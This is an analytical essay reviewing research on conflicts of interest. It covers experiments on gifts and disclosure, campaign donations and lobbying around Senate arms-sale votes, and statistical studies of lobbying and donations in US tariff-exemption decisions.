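Gifts also influence business decisions outside the laboratory. In *Hidden persuaders*, a field experiment, sales representatives gave business customers toothpaste at the start of negotiations, and on average brought in more than twice as much revenue as when they didn't. The effect was largest with store managers. Other experiments suggest that people inside organizations are more calculating, and return a favor partly according to how useful the giver may be later. If that also holds in government, a dinner from a possible future employer would influence an official more than the same dinner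 from someone else.

Malmendier and Schmidt contrast their one-off gifts with bribery experiments by Klaus Abbink and colleagues, in which one player could pay another to do something that harmed everyone else. Bribery lasted when the same two players met repeatedly, and became less common when players risked a penalty or were rotated between partners.

### Whether disclosure helps

In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosing an adviser's private interests should help if the person relying on the advice discounts it by the right amount.

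Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, used jars of coins to test how conflicts of interest affect advice. The 147 students were either advisers, who could examine each jar closely, or estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. The estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned up to $5.50 when the estimator guessed too high. A note under the advice sometimes revealed how the adviser was paid.

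Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports that study in full, along with a second one in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. In the second study, each adviser was paired with the same estimator for all four houses, and advisers who had to disclose their pay wrote the notice by hand. The table shows the averages. Exaggeration is the adviser's advice minus the adviser's private estimate, which also earned the adviser money if it was accurate.

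| | Adviser paid for accuracy, disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin jars: exaggeration | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Coin jars: estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Houses: exaggeration | $3,840 | $31,351 | $51,562 |
| Houses: how far the estimator discounted the advice | $805 | $11,216 | $25,609 |
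| Houses: estimator's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

In the house study, disclosure led estimators to discount the advice by about $14,000 more, but advisers exaggerated by about $20,000 more, so the estimators ended up worse off. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and that they may feel free to mislead someone who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments that tested both explanations and again found that disclosure could lead to more biased advice.

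A flaw in the coin study is that people tended to guess too low, so inflated advice was often closer to the truth, and estimators who discounted it could end up further away. The house study largely avoided this problem and found the clearer loss.

Warnings can fail even when nobody exaggerates in response. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from a person trying to push their answer up or down. The suggested figures strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings had no significant effect. An exporter's estimate of the business the country would lose by refusing a license could influence an official in the same way, even if the official knows where the estimate came from.

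Researchers disagree about how far these results apply. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that some experiments find disclosure useful, and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may limit the damage in practice. But they argue that the favorable experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

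### From the laboratory to a security review

None of these experiments tested licensing officers, procurement staff or intelligence analysts. The sums were small, and most of the experiments involved no risk of punishment. In the main version of the gift experiment, students lost nothing by favoring the giver, while an official who breaks the criminal conflict-of-interest law can go to prison. When Malmendier and Schmidt added disclosure and punishment to their experiment, the effect of gifts didn't fall significantly. Prison is a much stronger threat and should deter some deliberate favors, although officials may also have far more to gain. It should do less to reduce bias like the valuers', because people can't correct a bias they don't notice. A $3 bonus for accuracy was too small to show whether a larger reward would make people more careful.

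The participants also mostly judged alone, whereas several departments review an export license application. This could greatly reduce bias if the departments lean in different directions. In the two valuation experiments, the average estimate across the sellers' and buyers' advisers was $13.7 million in one and $13.9 million in the other, close to the professors' $14 million. The biases of a Commerce official who leans toward exporters and a Defense official who leans against them could cancel out in the same way if the two had equal influence, but Commerce has more because its Secretary appoints the chair who first rules on disputes.

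A committee whose members all share the same bias offers no such protection. Cain cites experiments in which groups bargained more selfishly than individuals, and suggests that advisers who see themselves as a group may become more self-interested toward outsiders.

Access to evidence may matter more than the number of reviewers. The estimators in the coin and house studies knew less than their advisers, so they had little other information to use once they stopped trusting the advice. A Defense analyst with intelligence reports on the buyer is in a stronger position. Cain expects disclosure to work better for experienced people who deal with such advice repeatedly, and gives "managers in government agencies" as an example. But if the official with the private interest is the only one who has looked into the buyer's military ties, everyone else depends on that official much as the estimators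 depended on their advisers.

Experience may not correct the bias either. In both disclosure studies, participants learned the true values in the later rounds and their estimates didn't improve significantly, though there were too few rounds to prove much. Officials usually get less feedback, because they may never find out where the chips went.

People are also poor judges of rules that apply to them. Carnegie Mellon University describes a study that began with objections to a hospital's new conflict-of-interest policy. The researchers asked professionals to assess such policies, presented as rules for either their own field or another. Physicians were harder on the rules for their own field, and financial planners showed a similar but stronger bias. In the US government, the person who appointed an official, rather than an outsider, usually grants any ethics waiver.

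## Campaign money, foreign lobbying and votes on arms sales

Senators' campaigns must disclose the donations they receive, so anyone can compare those donations with the senators' public votes on arms sales. The table lists the main Senate votes since 2016.

| Date | Proposed sale | For blocking | Against blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Tanks for Saudi Arabia, $1.15 billion | 27 | 71 |
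| June 2017 | Guided-bomb parts for Saudi Arabia, about $500 million | 47 | 53 |
| June 2019 | 22 sales to Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Jordan, $8.1 billion | 53 on two sales, 51 on the other 20 | 45 |
| November 2024 | Tank rounds, mortar rounds and bomb kits for Israel | 18, 19 and 17 | 79, 78 and 80 |
| June 2025 | Arms for Qatar and for the Emirates | 39 on each | 56 on each |
| April 2026 | Bulldozers and bombs for Israel | 40 and 36 | 59 and 63 |

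### Why the votes moved

Opposition to the Saudi sales nearly doubled in under three years, but several things besides the money changed in that time. The Obama administration backed the tanks, which supporters described as border defenses. It later put the bomb parts on hold, partly because of reports that Saudi aircraft had repeatedly hit civilian areas in Yemen. The Trump administration revived the sale, and all but five Democratic senators then voted to block it, along with four Republicans (Abramson, 2017, *Opponents Challenge Saudi Arms Sale*). In October 2018, Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. In June 2019, seven Republicans voted for the first two resolutions against Trump's emergency sales (Kessler and Abramson, 2019, *Saudi Arms Sales Hit Hurdles in U.S., UK*). Trump vetoed the three resolutions that reached him.

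Senate votes on arms sales to Israel shifted even faster. Twenty-seven Democrats voted to block a sale in July 2025, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Senate again fails to block weapons to Israel*, and 40 members of the Democratic caucus did so nine months later. AP's *Senate rejects effort to halt arms sales to Israel* (2026) links the shift to discontent with the Israeli government and with the wars in Gaza and Iran.

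In June 2025 the Senate voted on two resolutions to block arms deals because of President Trump's private interests. Democratic Senator Chris Murphy asked his colleagues to take a stand "against the corruption of American foreign policy" (Congressional Record, 2025). The Washington Examiner's *Senate rejects Democratic resolutions to block Trump's military deals* gives the grounds as a $400 million jet from Qatar and a $2 billion Emirati deal involving the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Trump said the jet was a gift to the Defense Department, and the White House has said that his children manage his assets in a trust and that he has no conflict of interest. Both resolutions failed, mostly along party lines. Democratic Senator Chris Coons voted against them even though he accused Trump of record corruption. His office's *Senator Coons Statement on Joint Resolution of Disapproval Vote*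 (2025) explains that he thought they would not hold Trump accountable. Votes on arms sales are therefore a poor guide to what senators think about conflicts of interest.

Senators can also vote against an arms sale to please voters and expect it to go ahead anyway, because Congress has never blocked a sale by joint resolution. Giroti (2026), in *Made in the U.S.A*, proposes that sales should instead need a resolution of approval, so that votes against a sale could stop it.

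### Donations on each side

Just Security's *Defense Industry Campaign Contributions Threaten to Influence Senate Vote* compared defense industry donations to senators on each side of the 2016 tank sale. Supporters had received an average of $33,716 a year, 57% more than the $21,484 that opponents had received. The median was 84% higher for supporters, so a few very large recipients don't explain the difference.

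Party could explain the difference in donations between supporters and opponents, though. Roughly 50 Republicans and 21 Democrats supported the tank sale, and 4 Republicans and 23 Democrats opposed it. If every Republican senator received $40,000 a year and every Democrat $20,000, however they voted, supporters would average about $34,000 and opponents about $23,000. These averages are close to the real figures, even though no donation in this example changed a vote.

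The same problem affects evidence from November 2018, when the House voted to remove the guarantee of a floor vote on a resolution to end US military support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen. *It's Not Just Trump* (Shaw, 2018) found that members who voted to block the resolution had received an average of $48,047 from the defense industry in the last election cycle, 75% more than the $27,505 average for the other side. The blockers were mostly Republicans, whose party then controlled the House and its committees. The member who received the most defense money, Mac Thornberry, chaired the Armed Services Committee, and arms makers have reason to give to that committee's chair whatever his views on Yemen.

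*Did pro-Israel cash affect Senate votes on Israel arms sales* (Semler, 2024) compares donations from pro-Israel groups to senators who voted on the sales in November 2024. The median was $197,974 for senators who voted to allow the sales and $63,613 for those who voted to block them. That ratio of three to one falls to two to one when means are used. All the senators who voted to block were Democrats or independents allied with them, so the two groups again differ by party. Votes to block a sale then more than doubled in 17 months. That is far too fast for past donations to senators to be the main cause, although the donations might have delayed the change.

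If an arms maker gives to senators who already agree with it, its donations will match their votes even if no senator changes their mind, as Just Security notes about its own figures. Local jobs can produce the same pattern, because a senator with a tank factory at home has a reason to support tank sales and also attracts the factory's donations. Robert Gates, a former defense secretary whom Just Security quotes, wrote that the armed services committees split mainly by "the location of the pork". *Economic Interests and Congressional Voting on Security Issues*, which covers key Senate votes from 1947 to 2000, argues that earlier research defined economic interests too narrowly by counting only military contracts and ignoring constituents' wider stake in foreign policy. It also notes that the effect of ideology on such votes changed greatly over the period, so a single control for ideology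 may not be enough.

### Designs that can separate money from agreement

One way around the problem is to study politicians who no longer need donations. Bronars and Lott (1997) found that donations to members of Congress fell sharply in their last term but their votes barely changed, which suggests that donors had backed people who already agreed with them. Semler left out four senators who weren't seeking re-election, because their retirement would have reduced their donations, but that drop would have made them a useful comparison group.

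Another way is to compare each member's votes over time. *Campaign Contributions and Rollcall Voting in the US House of Representatives* studied two votes on the same sugar policy, several years apart. It controls for everything about a district that stays constant, such as whether it grows sugar, and tests whether members whose sugar money changed were more likely to switch sides. The vote switched in 93 districts, and in 53 of them the same person had cast both votes. Changes in sugar money significantly affected the switches. The study treats this as a causal effect, but if a member privately decides to stop supporting the sugar program and donors hear of it, the money may fall because of the coming vote.

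This method would suit the Saudi votes of 2016, 2017 and 2019, since many senators voted in all three. The published comparisons for arms sales only compare averages. Even with this method, the results would be hard to interpret, because the president, the weapons and the news from Yemen changed between votes along with the money.

Controlling for party could remove part of the influence a researcher is trying to measure. Selling (2023), in *Either with Us or Against Us*, notes that political scientists have repeatedly failed to link companies' donations to the votes of the members who received them. He proposes that the influence works through parties, with a member siding with a firm that favors her party even if the firm never gave to her own campaign. If he is right, comparing members within one party would miss this effect.

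### What Saudi Arabia's agents reported

Foreigners may not donate to American campaigns, but a foreign government can hire American lobbyists who do. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires these lobbyists to report their clients, their political contacts and their own donations. The Center for International Policy (2018), a research and advocacy group, reviewed every report that Saudi Arabia's agents filed in 2017. It found about $27 million in Saudi spending on 29 registered firms and individuals, and 2,570 political activities. Of these activities, 1,409 were contacts with Congress, 744 with the media and 211 with the executive branch.

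Agents at the firms gave about $2.3 million to campaigns. At least $390,496 of that went to 75 members of Congress whose offices the same firms had contacted for Saudi clients. The total covers all foreign agents at each firm, including those who never worked for Saudi Arabia. The agents declared that they gave their own money on their own behalf, and the center says the donations were legal.

The center lists twelve cases in which a firm contacted a member's office and donated to that member on the same day. Some rows repeat a donation because the firm made two contacts, so the list contains ten separate donations, worth $19,650 in total, to nine members. A few such matches would occur by chance. For example, if firms had made 250 donations to members they lobbied, and had contacted each member on five of the year's roughly 250 working days, about five donations would fall on a day of contact.

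Two of the cases concern the bomb sale. On May 16, 2017, a lobbyist for the firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck phoned the office of Senator Tim Scott, a Republican, about the motion to block the sale, and donated $2,000 to him. On June 6 a colleague emailed the office of Senator Tom Udall, a Democrat, and the firm's political committee gave him $2,000. A week later Scott voted for the sale and Udall voted to block it.

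A comparison within one party is slightly more suggestive. The center's list of the ten largest recipients includes five Democratic senators. Two of them, Joe Manchin and Bill Nelson, voted to let the bomb sale proceed, compared with three of the other 43 senators in the Democratic caucus. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 8% of the time. But four of the five Democrats who supported the sale, including Manchin and Nelson, faced re-election in 2018 in states that Trump had won, and might have wanted to avoid opposing him. Heidi Heitkamp, who was in the same position and had received $20,000 from the firms, voted to block the sale.

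Ben Freeman, who ran the center's project, also studied the Senate's November 2018 vote to advance a resolution ending US support for the war in Yemen. In The American Conservative's *Meet the Senators Who Took Saudi Money*, he reports that 30 of the 37 senators who opposed the resolution had received donations from firms working for Saudi Arabia. He doesn't say how many of its supporters had, so the figure can't be used to compare the two groups. The two senators who had received the most, Tim Kaine ($41,650) and Nelson ($29,050), voted for the resolution. So did Bob Corker, who had received $2,700 from a lobbyist on the day he met the Saudi team from the lobbyist's firm. Dean Heller, who had voted against the Saudi arms sales of 2016 and 2017, opposed the resolution after receiving $27,150. Freeman concludes that donations don't necessarily determine votes, but he still sees strong Saudi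 influence among the 37 opponents.

Saudi lobbying failed on a more visible issue. In September 2016, one week after the Senate approved the tank sale, it voted 97 to 1 to override President Obama's veto of a law letting families of September 11 victims sue Saudi Arabia. POGO's *Saudi Arabia Lobbying Efforts in Spotlight* describes a campaign that flew veterans to Washington to argue against the law. Some of the veterans said they hadn't known that Saudi Arabia was paying. The lobbying for the tank sale was far quieter. It may have worked because few voters were watching, or it may have been unnecessary because most senators already supported the sale.

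### Foreign lobbying beyond Saudi Arabia

The largest study of foreign lobbying, *Foreign Influence in US Politics* (Grotteria, Miller and Naaraayanan 2023), concerns aid and subsidies. It covers more than 230,000 meetings between foreign agents and American officials from 2000 to 2018, including over 45,000 with staff of executive agencies. Countries that met officials more often received more aid. This could be because countries lobby hardest when aid is already on its way, so the study also used the deaths of legislators, which lobbying does not cause. After a legislator died, foreign firms whose governments' agents had met that legislator became 5 percentage points less likely to receive subsidies from the legislator's area than similar firms without the connection. The amount they received fell by 70%.

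The study also found that legislators who had more meetings with a country's agents took more privately sponsored trips there, while donations to them barely changed. A trip is closer to a personal benefit than campaign money is. Legislators also influence local subsidies much more directly than arms sales, so the 70% figure can't be applied to arms sales.

Quincy Institute's *Foreign Lobbying in the U.S.* counted nearly 130,000 political activities in 2022 and 2023, with Saudi Arabia first at 14,128 and the Emirates fourth at 7,704. The United States announced more than $29 billion in major arms sales to over half of the 20 most active countries in those years, but rich countries with security worries buy arms and hire lobbyists anyway, so the overlap doesn't show that lobbying led to the sales. Lobbyists for the Emirates arranged meetings with members of Congress to promote a sale of F-35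 fighters, but the talks stalled, partly over Washington's concerns about Emirati ties with China. The filings also leave out groups such as the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, which don't have to register as foreign agents if Americans fund and direct them. A study based on the filings would therefore miss most of the money in Semler's comparison.

### Elections and arms makers' revenue

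Presidents and prime ministers have an interest in approving arms sales even when nobody gives them money, because the orders create jobs before an election. Two months before the 1992 election, President George H. W. Bush announced a $9 billion sale of F-15 fighters to Saudi Arabia. Around the same time he lifted a decade-old ban on advanced arms for Taiwan, which led to a $5.8 billion order for F-16s. Most of the manufacturers were in states he needed to win.

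Klomp's *Defending election victory by attacking company revenues* (2023) examines how national elections affect the revenue of 269 arms companies in 25 countries from 2002 to 2016. After allowing for factors such as the governing party's politics, security threats and each company's past revenue, Klomp estimates that an election raises the revenue of the country's arms makers by about 0.9%, with 0.3% coming before the election and 0.6% after it. For American companies alone, the estimated total is about 3%. The rise after the election could come from governments signing contracts just before the vote and paying afterwards. Klomp notes that it could also come from governments postponing arms purchases until after the vote because voters dislike military spending.

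Balestra and Caruso, in *The impact of US elections on US defense industry*, separated out the military revenue of 103 American companies from 1996 to 2022. That revenue's growth was lower than usual in the year before a presidential election and higher in the election year. The period includes only seven presidential elections, and Klomp's study period includes four. All the companies went through the same elections, so adding companies does little to separate the effect of an election from that of a war or a budget deal in the same year.

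Both studies concern leaders' interest in staying in office, which no conflict-of-interest law requires them to give up, and neither measures personal gain. Klomp counts a company's total revenue, and Balestra and Caruso count only its military revenue, but both totals include sales to the company's own government, so a rise in either doesn't show that officials approved more exports.

### Approvals inside the executive branch

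There is little research on the approvals themselves. Just Security cites an article in the *Review of International Economics* that found democracies were less likely to approve arms exports when a leader faced re-election, the opposite of what the 1992 sales suggest. *Commercial Interests, Political Influence, and the Arms Trade* compared arms makers' campaign donations with US arms exports but couldn't draw strong conclusions about cause. Neither study measures what individual officials stood to gain.

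Congress receives notice only of sales the executive branch has already decided to make. To find out whether a private interest raised the approval rate, a researcher would also need the refusals, the risk that reviewers saw at the time, and the name of the official who decided each case. Senior officials publish their financial holdings, but the licensing files are confidential, so outsiders can't match those holdings to cases or even count how many chip licenses an official with shares in a chipmaker approved. Government auditors and congressional investigators can sometimes obtain the files, but they usually examine a small number of cases and look for broken procedures rather than statistical differences between officials.

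## Statistical studies of lobbying for case-by-case trade decisions

Outsiders can't see which export licenses BIS refuses, but they can see every request and decision in a similar program that the United States ran from 2018 to 2020. The Trump administration had imposed tariffs of up to 25% on a large share of imports from China, and companies could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to exempt a particular product.

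Like an export license, a tariff exemption was a yes-or-no decision on one company's request, made by officials with wide discretion. USTR asked whether the product was available outside China, whether the tariff would cause severe economic harm, and whether the product mattered to Made in China 2025, a Chinese industrial plan that includes robotics and AI. No single factor was essential, according to *USTR Should Fully Document Internal Procedures*, a report from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, so USTR might exempt a product that was available elsewhere if the tariff would cause severe harm.

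USTR granted 12.9% of the 52,746 requests it received. That total is about 24 times the number of decisions a researcher needs to detect a five-point gap in approval rates.

Like licensing officers, USTR's reviewers were also short of time. A small team of lawyers handled the first requests, and USTR later borrowed staff from other agencies and hired contractors. It granted about a third of the requests on the first of its four tariff lists, but only 5% on the third, which drew more than 30,000 requests. Companies couldn't appeal. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Transparency Needed if Section 301 Tariff Exclusion Process Resumes*, a trade law firm's summary of the GAO report, mentions a case file with no documents explaining USTR's final decision.

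### Donations to the governing party and to the opposition

Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, studied 7,015 requests from publicly traded companies, of which USTR approved 14.6%. For each company, the researchers added up donations to candidates in the 2016 election cycle from its political action committee, a fund that collects money from a company's staff and other associates. They divided the total by the company's assets because large companies tend to give more. Using 2016 donations reduces the risk that companies gave money to win exemptions, because the tariffs came two years later and falls in share prices suggest that investors hadn't expected them.

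Companies whose requests succeeded had given Republicans, who then held the presidency, an average of $3.80 per $1 million of assets, compared with $1.70 for companies whose requests failed. The successful companies had given Democrats less than the unsuccessful ones, $0.31 compared with $0.57.

The researchers then compared companies of similar size, profitability and investment, in the same industries and on the same tariff lists, and accounted for USTR's criteria. They found that an increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much companies differ) in donations to Republicans raised the chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points. A one-standard-deviation increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points, and one in lobbying expenses raised it by 2.15 points.

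For a typical company in the sample, with assets of about $7.3 billion, these steps amount to roughly $44,000 for Republicans, $13,000 for Democrats and $75,000 for lobbying. Each dollar donated to Democrats therefore lowered a company's chance of approval about three times as much as a dollar donated to Republicans raised it. Most donors gave to both parties but much more to Republicans, so on average their donations still improved their chances. Fotak and colleagues estimate that without political spending USTR would have approved about 930 requests instead of 1,024. The difference of 94 is a net figure, because some companies lost approvals they would otherwise have won.

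Companies were also more likely to win exemptions if they had hired lobbyists who worked for the Trump administration before or after being hired. Converted to the same scale as the other estimates, the advantage was about 3 points. Companies that had donated to Trump's inauguration did no better than others, and neither did companies whose directors had once worked for the federal government. A company's requests did better when its executives had given their own money to Republicans, but executives' gifts to Democrats made no significant difference.

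An approval raised the company's share price by about 0.5% over five days, which was worth about $51 million to the median company. Among companies that made political donations, approval raised the price by 2.2% for those that leaned less toward Republicans and had no clear effect for those that leaned more. Fotak and colleagues conclude that investors already expected Republican donors to win approval. But this comparison covers only 254 approvals, and the corresponding test on rejections was inconclusive.

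### How solid the donation results are

The results for donations held up in most checks, including those that left out Republican-leaning states or the industries that give most to Republicans, and those that accounted for the number of jobs at each company. They also held when the researchers compared companies from the same state, although the effect of lobbying was no longer statistically significant in those comparisons. One demanding test used 1,836 requests in which different companies asked about products with the same customs code and got different answers. In that test, the penalty for donating to Democrats remained clear, but the advantage for Republican donors was only marginally significant.

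The sample is smaller than it looks, however. The average company filed about 19 requests, so the 7,015 requests came from roughly 360 companies, and only about a third were from companies with a political action committee. The effects of donations also became only marginally significant when the researchers used the logarithm of the dollar amounts instead of dividing donations by assets. Finally, the researchers calculated margins of error by grouping the requests by tariff list, and four lists are too few for that method to be dependable.

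One result conflicts with the paper's own data. Fotak and colleagues estimate that products covered by Made in China 2025 were 67 percentage points less likely to win an exemption, and say that USTR almost never approved such requests. But in their table of averages, these products make up 62% of approved requests and only 35% of rejected ones. In a simpler version of their model, the penalty is 12 points. This doesn't overturn the findings on donations, but it suggests the model handles USTR's most important criterion badly.

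The estimated return on donations is also implausibly large. Fotak and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in donations to Republicans is worth about $39 million to a company with 20 requests, or about $900 per dollar given. They suggest that companies limit their donations because the other party may punish them when it takes power. Alternatively, donations may partly reflect something the data don't capture, such as a long relationship between a company and the Republican Party.

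### Lobbying, company size and Chinese subsidiaries

Total lobbying expenses are a crude measure of lobbying for an exemption because they also cover taxes, labor law and other issues. Eldes, Lee and Osgood (2025), in *Trade lobbying works (for big firms)*, instead read several thousand lobbying disclosures to find out which companies had lobbied specifically on these tariffs. They then compared the results of all 52,746 exemption requests, including those from private companies.

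Companies that lobbied on the tariffs were 10 to 16 percentage points more likely to win an exemption, depending on which other factors the model included. The article writes these figures as percentages, but they are percentage points, so a company with a 13% chance would have risen to between 23% and 29%. The estimate stayed in about this range when the researchers matched lobbying companies with similar ones that hadn't lobbied. It also stayed positive when they gave each company equal weight regardless of how many requests it had filed, and when they assumed that many unsuccessful companies had lobbied without disclosing it.

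The estimated effect of lobbying differs greatly by size, which the averages do not show. All figures in the table are estimated changes in the chance of approval from lobbying, in percentage points.

| Company | Goods producers only | Service companies included |
|---|---|---|
| Small | About 4, not significant | No significant gain |
| Large | 40 | 39 |
| Very large | 45 | 30 |
| Very large, no subsidiary in China | 50 | 30 |
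| Very large, with a subsidiary in China | About 0 | 11 |

Eldes and colleagues argue that USTR wanted to limit the damage to the US economy without granting so many exemptions that the tariffs became ineffective. An exemption for a large employer protects more jobs than one for a small firm. Helping a company with factories in China would partly benefit Chinese workers, and officials may also have disapproved of companies that had moved production there.

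Some of these gains may not come from lobbying, because companies choose whether to lobby. A company with a strong case has more reason to lobby and may also write a better application. The researchers could control for a company's size and industry, but not for how persuasive its evidence was. Gains of 40 or 50 points are probably too large to attribute to lobbying alone.

Yan (2025), in *The Informational Value of Lobbying in the Tariff Exclusion Process*, found a much smaller effect in almost the same set of requests. Yan grouped subsidiaries with their parent companies, because a parent often pays for lobbying while a subsidiary files the request. Yan also accounted for how easily buyers could switch suppliers. With these adjustments, lobbying added 5 percentage points to the chance of approval, or 3.4 points in a different statistical model. Of the 203 corporate groups that lobbied,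 89 won no exemptions.

### Information or favors

Eldes and colleagues think lobbying worked mainly by signaling how much a company cared, since the application form already gave USTR the facts. They doubt that companies were trading political support for exemptions, because most of them lobbied Congress instead of USTR or the White House. They also found that lobbying was no more effective for companies that gave heavily to Republicans.

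Yan turned the signaling idea into a mathematical model. In the model, a company lobbies if

B × (P₁ − P₀) > c

where B is what the exemption is worth to the company, P₁ and P₀ are its chances of approval with and without lobbying, and c is the cost of lobbying. If lobbying adds 5 points to the chance of approval, a company with $10 million at stake would pay up to $500,000 for it, but one with $1 million at stake would pay no more than $50,000. Lobbying therefore tells officials that a company has a lot to lose. Lobbyists also supply evidence, which the officials read with some error. USTR approves a request if the expected benefit to its own goals, plus a random political factor, is above zero.

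Yan estimates that lobbying reduced the economic loss from the tariffs by about 18%. In the model, lobbying raises the share of exemption requests that USTR approves from 4.8% to 7.9% and directs exemptions to the products that need them most. It also lowers the average tariff from 24.3% to 20.7%, because the government foresees that a higher tariff would push more companies into paying for lobbyists. But the model assumes that lobbying only gives the government information and can't change its political preferences. The 18% estimate therefore assumes that lobbying involved no favors, and isn't evidence that there were none.

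Yan names export controls as another area where officials depend on information from the companies they regulate. But the model assumes that the exemptions worth most to companies are the ones that best serve the government's goals. That is reasonable for tariffs, where harm to companies was one of the criteria, but much less so for a security review, because the sale an exporter most wants may be to a buyer with a military purpose and a large budget.

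The evidence on lobbying can't show whether companies gained by informing officials or by doing them favors, since lobbying would help in either case. The penalty for donating to Democrats is better evidence on this question. A donation in 2016 gave USTR no information about whether a factory could find a part outside China in 2019. If donations only bought access, donors to the opposition might have gained nothing, but there is no obvious reason they should have done worse than companies that gave to nobody. Fotak and colleagues therefore interpret the penalty as retaliation. A model of simple payment for favors doesn't predict the penalty either, because an official who only wanted money would have no reason to turn away a company for having once supported the other side.

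Companies and officials probably hadn't made explicit deals, because the tariffs didn't exist when the companies donated in 2016. Officials may have rewarded past loyalty and punished its absence, perhaps to encourage future donations. "Political favoritism" describes this better than "quid pro quo", the term Fotak and colleagues use.

Companies that gave to Democrats may also have differed in ways that USTR had good reason to consider, which could explain the results without favoritism. For example, Eldes and colleagues found that having a subsidiary in China was a serious disadvantage, and Fotak and colleagues didn't control for it. If companies with Chinese subsidiaries also gave more to Democrats, some of the apparent punishment for donations was really a response to the subsidiaries. Nobody has published a test of this, though it would be simple to run by combining the two datasets.

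### The steel and aluminum exemptions

A second exemption program ran at the same time under the same president. In March 2018 the administration put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminum from most countries. BIS made the final decisions on which products to exempt, on the advice of another Commerce Department agency. American metal producers could object to an exemption request by claiming that they could supply the product.

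Fotak and colleagues repeated their analysis on 14,671 of these requests and found no significant effect of donations or lobbying. Approval depended heavily on whether any producer had objected and whether anyone made the product in the United States. The researchers attribute the difference to transparency and to oversight by the Commerce Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog who reports to both the department and Congress.

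| | Tariffs on Chinese goods | Steel and aluminum tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | USTR | Commerce Department (BIS) |
| Requests in the study | 7,015 | 14,671 |
| Share approved | 14.6% | 88.8% |
| Average donations to Republicans per $1 million of assets | $2.01 | $0.14 |
| Average donations to Democrats per $1 million of assets | $0.53 | $0.09 |
| Model's estimate for Republican donations | +0.055 | +0.064, not significant |
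| Model's estimate for Democratic donations | −0.161 | −0.257, not significant |

The last two rows give the model's raw estimates for each extra dollar donated per $1 million of assets. The estimates for steel and aluminum have the same signs as those for Chinese goods and are slightly larger, but they are too imprecise to be statistically significant. The effect of Republican donations could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.7, a range that includes both zero and an effect more than ten times as large as the one for Chinese goods. Relative to their assets, companies in the steel and aluminum sample had given Republicans about a fourteenth as much as those in the Chinese goods sample, so the data contain little variation for measuring an effect. The study therefore didn't find favoritism in this program, but it didn't rule it out.

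The two programs differed in more than oversight. Steel requests often had an opponent who had money at stake and knew the product, and that opponent may have restrained officials more than any auditor did. The programs differed less in transparency than Fotak and colleagues suggest, because USTR also published requests and accepted public comments. With only two programs to compare, nobody can tell which difference mattered.

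The inspector general's findings make it hard to treat the steel program as a model of good oversight. *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, 2019) examined more than 100 meetings and phone calls between officials and interested companies and found no official record of what the participants discussed in any of them. BIS officials reconsidered several approved requests because an objector asked them to, although the auditors found no evidence that any decision changed. BIS also changed a screening criterion within days of hearing from an objector, and the auditors expected the change to increase rejections. Fotak and colleagues cite this report as evidence that the China program lacked oversight, but it criticizes the steel program.

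The final audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021), examined 115 requests that had drawn objections. In 41%, Commerce staff had recommended denial although the objecting producer had not fully provided the required information. In 58%, staff hadn't recorded how they decided whether American producers could supply enough of the product. Senior officials could change a recommendation without recording why. One company said it had paid more than $40 million in tariffs on tinplate after Commerce refused its requests, even though the company was still testing whether the American producer's tinplate was good enough. BIS broadly accepted the recommendations addressed to it, while the agency that advised BIS accepted two of its four.

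The weaknesses the auditors found mostly favored companies that objected to exemptions, and the auditors didn't report that donors got better treatment. Fotak and colleagues count an objection as one of the program's legitimate criteria, so if a steelmaker used political influence to get its objections believed, their test would classify the resulting refusals as proper.

Oversight may still have discouraged favors, but most of that effect would have come from the prospect of an audit. The auditors began work in October 2018, seven months after the program started, and warned about improper influence a year later. By the end of June 2019, before that warning, BIS had already decided nearly 55,000 requests. The results are consistent with officials behaving better when they expect someone to check their work, but they don't show that an inspector general is enough to keep money from influencing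 BIS decisions.

### Defense contracts after September 2001

Companies with political connections usually differ from other companies, and they may become politically active because they expect government business. Ağca and Igan (2015) tried to get around this problem in *The Lion's Share* by studying the rapid, unplanned growth of the US defense budget after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the invasion of Afghanistan. They compared federal contracts in the fiscal year before the attacks with those two years later, when the budget reflected the war.

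Defense contracts nearly doubled in size for companies that lobbied, and for companies whose directors had worked in the armed forces or served on another board with someone who had. For companies without these connections, the increase was less than 10%. Contracts from civilian agencies such as the Agriculture and Transportation departments showed no similar pattern, which makes it less likely that connected companies were simply growing faster everywhere. Campaign donations were also associated with larger defense contracts, but that result was less robust.

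The September 11 attacks were a surprise, but for the later period Ağca and Igan counted lobbying during all of 2001, including the months when companies already knew that more money was coming. Connected companies were also unusual. Only 4% of the companies that won defense contracts lobbied, and less than 1% had military connections on their boards. If these were the established makers of aircraft and munitions, a war would have increased their orders even without any favors. The study did not measure whether the connected companies delivered worse equipment or charged more.

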